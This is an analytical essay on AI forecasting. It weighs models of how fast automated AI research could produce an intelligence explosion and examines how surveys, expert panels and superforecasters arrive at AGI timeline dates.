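So the equation fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. If λ − β is −0.2 instead, the software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

| λ − β | First 10 doublings | Next 10 doublings | Total time for a ten-billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 months | 9 months | 46 months |
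| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| −0.2 | 10 years | 40 years | about 330 years |

Real software can't improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that nobody will ever get the performance of a top expert out of a basic calculator. As software nears such a limit, each improvement gets harder to find, so accelerating progress slows down and then stops. Progress that slows from the start has the same limit but may take centuries to get near it. The speed of takeoff depends on how much AI improves before the limit starts to slow progress.

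Davidson and Houlden, working at the research organisation Forethought, guessed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. They supposed that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations, 10,000 times as many as the perhaps 10^24 in a person's lifetime of learning. They then added gains from exceeding the brain's efficiency. The brain has a huge number of connections but receives little data, and a rule for training language models suggests that a smaller brain with much more data could learn equally well with far less computation. Their colleague James Tillman doubts these additional gains. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

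### Estimating the returns to software research

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, so they estimate the ratio r = λ ÷ β. r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs such as staff.

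Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's measurement of how quickly researchers reduced the computing power needed to train image-recognition programs. They then adjust that rate for the ways an intelligence explosion would differ.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Companies can use efficiency gains to train more capable models | 2.8 |
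| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find algorithms that need ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably have worsened by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the original measurement only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out, and several of those adjustments are judgement calls. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

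*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) collects other estimates, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess, two by Ho and Whitfill, and an earlier range by Davidson and Daniel Eth.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
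| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether software progress would be self-reinforcing. The estimate for language models, the most relevant field, is the most favourable, but it comes from a period when computing power was growing rapidly.

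Tadepalli also objects to the growth equation itself, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore treats efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The tasks that still need people delay the rest if only efficiency improves, and the company gains little if only capability improves, because it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

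Capability and efficiency each have their own ratio, and both ratios have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, based largely on METR's time horizon. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, because AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff almost as fast, about 2.4-fold. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs are noisy and mostly describe the past.

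The rate of efficiency progress affects the outcome of these simulations more than all the other inputs combined. An intelligence explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ about tenfold, and AI companies probably have much better data than they have released.

### How much progress would fit into a year

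Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 determines the long-run outcome, but it makes less difference in the first year or two. The initial speed also matters a great deal. Davidson and Houlden begin at the point where a company has replaced each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume this makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Software had been doubling in quality about every three months, so at the median the first doubling would take about 11 days.

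They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power. Matching three years of overall progress through software alone would therefore take six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. With their median value for the effect of researchers working in parallel, those doublings would take about 6 months if r stayed at 1.2 and about 17 months if it stayed at 0.8. So AI could improve very quickly for a year or two even if no self-sustaining explosion followed.

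In their full model r falls as software approaches its limit. The model gives these rough probabilities:

| Overall AI progress, from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

Davidson and Houlden also estimate, very roughly, that a superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of ordinary progress beyond their starting point. They guess that AI superintelligent in every cognitive field might need another four years of such progress. On these estimates, their model gives about a 20% chance of full superintelligence within a year of automated AI research, roughly the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

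A fast takeoff as defined here allows two years, so its probability should be higher than 20%. Companies would also probably keep adding chips, which the model leaves out and which should raise the probability further. But the model assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and a pause would make a fast takeoff less likely. If AI takes over AI research well before AGI arrives, part of the intelligence explosion would already have happened by then, and the gap from AGI to superintelligence could be short even if the whole process took several years.

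### Experiments need computing power

An AI company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and the tests would compete for the same chips. Erdil, who used to help run Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind, has long made this argument. In 2025 he and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

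How serious the problem is depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it always can to some degree:

research effort = √(labour × computing power)

With 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, labour rises 900-fold and research effort 30-fold. (Duplicated work brings the speed-up in software progress down to about 15-fold.) But suppose labour and computing power are much harder to substitute for each other, as in

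research effort = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ labour + 1 ÷ computing power)

If labour and computing power both start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort can never rise above 2. A billion AI researchers would be barely more useful than a hundred. Both equations fit a world in which labour and computing power have always grown together, so past data does little to settle the disagreement. According to Tadepalli, published estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli's own model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its 49% doesn't account for this objection.

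People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments. AI could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully and waste fewer runs on bugs. Researchers in the field interviewed by the *AI 2027* forecasters said that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by only about 40%. That suggests computing power is not an absolute limit, but the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't been in. Their estimate was also for human researchers with less computing power than usual, and may not apply to AI systems doing research in far greater numbers.

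Small experiments may also fail to find the best ideas. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, so an AI that tests them in small runs would wrongly discard them. The same fact may have inflated estimates of r. If companies discover an algorithm and then train much larger models with it, its measured benefit grows partly because of the extra computing power.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much. In his invented example, a year's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient by the usual method and 2.5 times as efficient when computing power is held fixed. On a logarithmic scale, that lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. This cut is small compared with the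 other uncertainties, but it is enough to push r below 1, from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson and Houlden's figure already includes a larger correction for fixed hardware, so it may not need another. Even a smaller cut would push Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 below 1.

### Steps that cannot be hurried

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its AI in steps. Researchers have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle the generation time. He proves that capabilities can go to infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough.

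The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets this condition. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But if training a model always takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four cycles a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total gain in any year is finite too.

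This rules out the infinity in the equation, which nobody in the field seems to expect, but still allows a fast takeoff. Successive three-month cycles could improve AI 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, or about 33,000-fold in a year. Ord thinks we should by default expect a successful feedback loop to produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Long cycles matter more if the improvement per cycle is modest. If AI only doubled every three months, it would improve 16-fold in a year.

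Companies can also shorten the cycle by adjusting an existing model or giving it better supporting software, without training a new one from scratch, or by using some of their efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. Davidson and Houlden included retraining in a version of their model, and their overall conclusion didn't change. Making new chips is harder to speed up, but that mostly limits how long an explosion could continue after the gains from software run out.

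### Slow adoption and human bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think of AI as a "normal technology" that people and institutions will take decades to absorb. Their evidence is mainly about the wider economy, where firms have to reorganise work before a new technology helps them much. An AI company can use its own models as soon as they are ready, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent superintelligence inside that company. But it could slow progress indirectly if customers didn't spend enough to pay for more chips.

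Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its research tasks, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. Once AI does every task that someone can specify, people will still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. AI might even make research less varied if everyone relies on the same few models for ideas.

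Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against the strongest form of this view, because it suggests that partial automation has already made progress faster. But the company's chart still showed nothing at the highest level of automation, and a twofold speed-up is far less than ten years of progress in one year. If the work in between proves hard to automate, it would limit how fast research can go, like the human-only tasks in Tadepalli's model.

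Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear as research speeds up. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he argued that present AI's need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had fully automated AI research. This assumes that automated researchers can solve the problem inside a data centre. If AI has to learn from long experience in the outside world, better algorithms would reduce how much experience it needs, but getting that experience might still take time.

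### How likely forecasters and researchers think it is

In the same conversation, on 27 November 2026, Erdil said the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about the software-only explosion, which Erdil described as something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought it "maybe" 10–20% likely over the next three years. Patel summarised Erdil's view as around a 20% chance that, before 2029, an explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

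Erdil's estimate of 10–20% is high for a sceptic. Davidson and Houlden's model gives between 10% and 20% for ten years of progress in six months, but only if AI has already automated AI research. Erdil's figure also has to cover the chance that AI doesn't get that far within three years. So Erdil may not expect a slower takeoff than Davidson and Houlden did in 2025, although Erdil described the event loosely. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation also seems much earlier than Erdil's previous forecast. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, has a chapter entitled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

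The forecast of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, falls between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's but uses a shorter deadline. In an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development.

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups of AI researchers about a version of Good's argument, which says that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2022 the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. In 2023 slightly more than half of respondents gave it at least that high a chance.

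Researchers gave much lower odds when AI Impacts asked about superintelligence directly. In 2016 the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would vastly outperform humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. In 2022 the median chance was 60% within 30 years of HLMI. A researcher could accept the explosion argument and still give a low answer, because the question also covers physical work. Alexander's 25% to 50% chance is for an easier target, above-genius AI within two years of AGI. Even so, the typical respondent seems to have thought a fast takeoff was possible but unlikely. All three surveys came before AI had measurably sped up AI research.

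## Surveys of AI researchers

People who publish their own dates for AGI are a self-selected group. They think about the subject far more than most researchers do, and some of them took it up because they already expected AGI soon. A survey can also reach a researcher who works on image compression and has never written about superintelligence.

The longest series of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's organization AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones, up to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

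### The dates since 2016

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four venues, and the number of responses nearly quadrupled.

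The date for HLMI hardly moved in the first six years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put it at 2059, which later analyses changed to 2060. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. The date for FAOL moved 26 years later over the same period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reported that 65% of researchers already thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while only 11% thought it had been slower.

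Both dates moved much earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, though the new venues may also have changed the mix of respondents. Counting from the year of each survey, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93. Both waits fell by a little over a third, even though the two questions produce very different dates. This suggests that the surveys are more reliable for detecting a change in expectations than for predicting a year.

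AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and received 1,580 responses. The report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, came out in September 2026. Its subtitle implies that expectations had moved earlier again, so the dates from the 2023 survey are probably already later than what researchers expect. Those dates remain the usual point of comparison, and Sarma and colleagues used them in their April 2026 review.

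### Two other polls

Some comparisons put the AI Impacts surveys on one line with two other polls, which asked about easier milestones.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, under the older, less demanding definition.

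That is 21 years earlier than the date AI Impacts got in 2016, but the two surveys defined the milestone differently. In the earlier survey, the milestone was a machine that matches a typical worker in most professions. In the AI Impacts survey, it was a far more capable machine that beats every worker at every task. The gap therefore doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic between the surveys.

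The poll is more useful for comparing types of expert, because all four groups answered the same question. The median was 2040 among people at the AGI conferences, who had presumably chosen the field because they thought AGI was achievable, and 2050 among the most-cited authors. Enthusiasm for AGI seems to have made some difference, but the ten-year gap is much smaller than the effects of question wording described below.

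Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in 2022. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That date is almost the same as the AI Impacts date for a much harder milestone. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own, because Zhang and colleagues changed many questions.

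Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016. The group's forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, though 14 years is a large change in a forecast of about 50 years.

### How three answers become a headline year

No respondent in 2023 had to agree with 2047. It comes from a calculation with two steps.

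AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of reaching a milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others for the chance that the milestone will be reached within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. Either way, each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability against time.

AI Impacts then fits a complete curve to each person's points, using a gamma distribution, which is a lopsided hump with a long right tail. Two numbers determine its shape, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly, and the closest match is used instead. Using a gamma distribution also means assuming that the event will happen eventually, so the curve can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks it may never happen.

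In the second step, AI Impacts averages the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. The HLMI date from the 2023 survey is based on 1,714 responses.

Suppose only three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, had answered in 2023. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person's curve starts at zero in 2023 and connects their answers with straight lines.

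| Respondent | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 86% |
| Ben | 2035 | 2050 | 2090 | 58% |
| Carla | 2080 | 2150 | 2300 | 6% |

There are at least three ways to get a single year from this table:

- The median respondent is Ben, whose 50% year is 2050.
- The average of the three curves reaches 50% in 2058, since (86 + 58 + 6) ÷ 3 = 50.
- The average of the three 50% years is (2040 + 2050 + 2150) ÷ 3 = 2080.

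Averaging the curves gives a later date than the median respondent's because Carla's curve adds almost nothing to the total by 2058. Ana's and Ben's probabilities therefore have to average 72% before the group's average reaches 50%. But averaging the curves limits how much one person can affect the result. If Carla moved her 50% year from 2150 to 2500 and kept her 10% year, the average of the three 50% years would rise from 2080 to 2197, while the averaged curve would still reach 50% in 2058.

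Ben gives a 90% chance by 2090, but the group's averaged curve doesn't reach 90% until about 2225. By then, only Carla's forecast still changes the average.

In the 2016 survey, the averaged curves gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. The median answers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, were 50 and 100 years. Averaging moved the first date much earlier because a minority expected FAOL soon, and the second date later because another minority expected it to take centuries. An average can therefore make a group look very uncertain when many of its members are fairly sure of different dates. Part of the difference may also come from the average including people who gave probabilities instead of years.

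### Adamczewski's reanalysis

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines these choices one by one using the 2023 data. Replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points changed the combined result only slightly, and two other choices mattered more.

He combined the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL. AI Impacts had reported them separately, and people who quoted the survey mostly cited the HLMI date, which is 69 years earlier than the FAOL date. In its first post on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts also gave a forecast that left out the FAOL answers, and said it did so "biasedly".

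He also used the median of the curves instead of the mean, though he was unsure which was better and thought the mean was a reasonable option. The median is convenient because it gives the same answer whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. In the example above, Ben has both the middle probability for 2050 and the middle year for 50%. With means, averaging the probabilities gave 2058, while averaging the years gave 2080.

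Adamczewski's combined result was a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or all occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. In AI Impacts' own analysis, FAOL has only a 50% chance by 2116. Much of the difference arises because the median does not depend on how far away the most distant answers are, such as Carla's.

Adamczewski's early figure is also much less favourable to short timelines than the usual headline figure. AI Impacts gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while Adamczewski gives the combined milestone a 20% chance by 2048. He advises against reporting only the year in which the chance reaches 50%. With a range from 20% to 80%, readers are less likely to mistake the result for a prediction that something will happen in a particular year. Ord has the same objection to forecasts that give a single date.

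### Asking for years or for probabilities

People asked for the probability of an event by a given year tend to give later dates than people asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. AI Impacts has found this repeatedly and combines both kinds of answer so that the result doesn't depend on only one.

One likely reason is that the questions encourage different starting points. Respondents who are asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving are already imagining that it arrives, and only have to decide when. If they are instead asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, they may first think about how extraordinary that would be, and then choose a modest number such as 10%.

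Small differences between low probabilities imply large differences between dates. If the chance is the same every year, a 10% chance within 20 years means the probability reaches 50% after about 132 years, while a 20% chance means it does so after about 62. Many people would have trouble explaining why they chose 10% rather than 20%, but the choice moves the 50% date by about 70 years.

### Tasks or occupations

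Changing "tasks" to "occupations" has an even larger effect. In 2023 the averaged curves were as follows.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL: machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Both curves are close to what a constant yearly chance would produce, about 3% for HLMI and 0.75% for FAOL. Few respondents can have had such a process in mind, but averaging the forecasts of people who expect very different dates often produces this shape. At these rates, the chance of HLMI by 2031 would be roughly 20% and the chance of FAOL about 6%. By 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%, FAOL would be at about 17%.

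Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by any given year, but respondents rated it only a third as likely.

AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the people who answered about occupations were not a more sceptical group. The difference shows that the same population of researchers would have given a very different date if AI Impacts had asked everyone the other question. It does not show that any one person holds contradictory beliefs, because each person answered only one question.

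The FAOL question also came after more specific ones. Respondents first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over, so they had a difficult case in mind when they reached FAOL. The people who answered about HLMI had only the abstract phrase "every task", and could easily agree that machines would do every task by 2047 without thinking about jobs such as midwife or diplomat.

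The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL question lacked. This difference can't explain much of the gap. For it to bring 50% down to 17% by itself, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance of a disruption large enough to rule out FAOL by 2047.

### What the respondents believe

If thinking about hard cases causes the gap, the later date may be closer to what researchers would conclude after more thought. The HLMI date would then be too early by their own standards, and the survey would support forecasts of AGI in the 2030s less than it seems to.

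But thinking about occupations could also mislead people by bringing to mind licences, trade unions and customers who prefer a human. AI Impacts asked only whether the machines could be built, but some people may have answered a question about adoption anyway. If so, the later date is partly a forecast of how society will respond, and the HLMI date is the better guide to what researchers expect of the technology.

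A third possibility is that most respondents had no date in mind until someone asked for one. They know a great deal about their own part of the field, but may never have had a reason to estimate when machines will do everything. An answer made up on the spot will depend heavily on whatever the question brings to mind. This seems to me the most likely explanation of the 69-year gap, and it also fits the effect of asking for probabilities.

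Wording doesn't affect every answer this much. AI Impacts used four versions of a question about the chance that advanced AI leads to something like human extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, as Grace noted in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 when replying to critics of the method. These answers are much more consistent than the ones about dates, though perhaps partly because 5% is a natural choice for anyone who thinks a risk is small but real.

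Researchers also disagree widely when the question is worded the same way. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and respondents from North America expected it in 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably read many of the same papers, so technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the 44-year difference.

The usefulness of Adamczewski's combined figure depends on which explanation is right. If HLMI and FAOL are imperfect measures of the same belief, combining them should cancel some of the error. If respondents had two different events in mind, such as a technical breakthrough and its adoption, the combined date does not describe either one.

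### Who answers

AI Impacts chooses which researchers to contact without knowing what they think about AGI, which is the main advantage of a survey over a collection of blog posts. The advantage shrinks if the people who reply are unrepresentative, and about 85% of those contacted in 2023 didn't respond.

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently, but credited AI Impacts with trying to reduce the problem. Sarma and colleagues raise a related concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

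The possible effect is large. Suppose the people who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while those who didn't would have given it 30%. The figure for all the researchers contacted would then be

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%

There is no direct evidence that the two groups differ by this much. If they differ in the way the critics suggest, the survey's dates are earlier than those researchers as a whole would give. The dates could still be accurate forecasts, because the researchers who didn't reply could be wrong.

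### Thought, practice and delay

Survey respondents answer many questions in one sitting, on subjects from particular tasks to the long-run effects of AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo have spent years on a few milestones and publish their reasons, so when one of their forecasts fails, other people can find the assumption that caused the error. The survey date of 2047 has no such explanation, because it averages the answers of people who may have reasoned in entirely different ways.

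Publishing at a good conference is also no evidence of skill at forecasting. Researchers find out within weeks whether an experiment worked, but they get no feedback on a forecast of HLMI in 2047 for decades. Averaging many answers removes some of the random error, but not errors that most respondents share, such as expecting progress to continue at the pace they remember from earlier in their careers.

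On the other hand, someone who has spent years on a detailed model can become attached to it, and forecasters who read each other's work may all make the same mistake. Most of the survey's respondents are outside that small group, so the breadth of their answers helps keep readers from mistaking one group's assumptions for the opinion of the whole field.

Surveys on this scale are also slow. The report on the December 2024 survey came out about 21 months after researchers answered. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 38-fold in that time. An individual forecaster can respond to a new model within days, as Greenblatt and Cotra did in spring 2026, but survey respondents can't revise their answers until someone asks them again. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium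 Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in the month the report appeared.

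## Forecasting panels, superforecasters and prediction markets

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so it can detect changes of opinion much sooner than a survey run every year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. Its members are more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a tested record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political questions.

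About a third of the experts work on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry in roughly equal numbers. The institute looks for people near the top of their fields, so they are less typical of ordinary researchers than AI Impacts' respondents, but they get more practice at forecasting and write down their reasons. In the first three monthly rounds, pairs of expert groups gave significantly different answers in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The panel's economists were therefore not noticeably more sceptical than its computer scientists. Individuals differ much more than these groups do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

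### The panel's AGI date

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is stricter than Alexander's definition, because AI that fell short in even one such occupation would not qualify.

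Members forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. The forecast dates assume that it does, so we multiply the probability for each date by 0.8 to get the overall chance.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
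| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if the chance rises evenly over that period. Reading the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts the date about seven years too early. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall 50% date must be some years after that.

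The conversion is rough because the 80% figure and the 2050 date are separate medians and may come from different people.

| Member | Chance before 2100 | 50% date if it happens | Overall chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 2050 | Soon after 2050 |
| Emil | 80% | 2080 | After 2080 |
| Fay | 50% | 2040 | End of 2099 |

The two medians are again 80% and 2050, but the median of the last column is after 2080 instead of 2057. The real error is probably smaller, since people who doubt that AGI will ever come tend to expect it late if it does.

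Even allowing for this, the panel's forecast is much later than the individual forecasts near 2031. Its overall chance by 2039 is about 20%, while Alexander gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034. Some of that gap comes from the stricter definition and from waiting for a majority to agree. The panel also answered six months before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that the panel's members had already tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

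The institute has twice asked its panel what level AI will reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, which is perhaps the nearest the panel has come to a forecast of superintelligence.

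The Forecasting Research Institute's posts about two later waves contain no new AGI date. The ninth wave was about risks (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026), and the tenth, in June and July, was about benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave, has some bearing on takeoff because it reports what members expect if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. In that case the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Regulation or slow adoption could hold growth down even if superintelligence existed, but most of these experts evidently don't expect the sharp rise in output that Alexander describes for the late 2030s.

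### Letting the panel decide

Forecasters usually want a question to have exact resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For AGI, such rules tend to become outdated. An AI may easily pass a test that looked demanding in 2020 and still be unable to hold a job. If a panel decides instead, its members can use judgement and consider developments nobody foresaw when the question was written.

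The drawback is that members are then forecasting one another's opinions. AGI might exist for a year before most of them were convinced, or they might be so impressed by a system that they overlooked its cost. The institute also plans to run the panel only through 2028, so someone would have to reconvene it for a vote in the 2040s.

This method caused a dispute over the panel's first wave. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked members what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each description fitted best. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A member who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose something slower should answer 30%, even though that member sees no chance that a majority will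 choose "rapid".

The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that even perfect reasoners would give different numbers when asked for a share of votes than when asked for a probability, and that many members had probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. If so, the 23% mixes the two kinds of answer, and they can't be separated afterwards. titotal recommended asking directly for a probability. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

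The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this fault, because its answer is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The 80% is therefore a true probability, but of the panel's vote.

### Superforecasters before ChatGPT

In 2022 superforecasters expected advanced AI much later than experts did. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months and rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts. They stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

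Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives a median date for advanced AI of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The typical superforecaster's 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120. To count as advanced AI, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn an old video game within 100 hours of play. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question.

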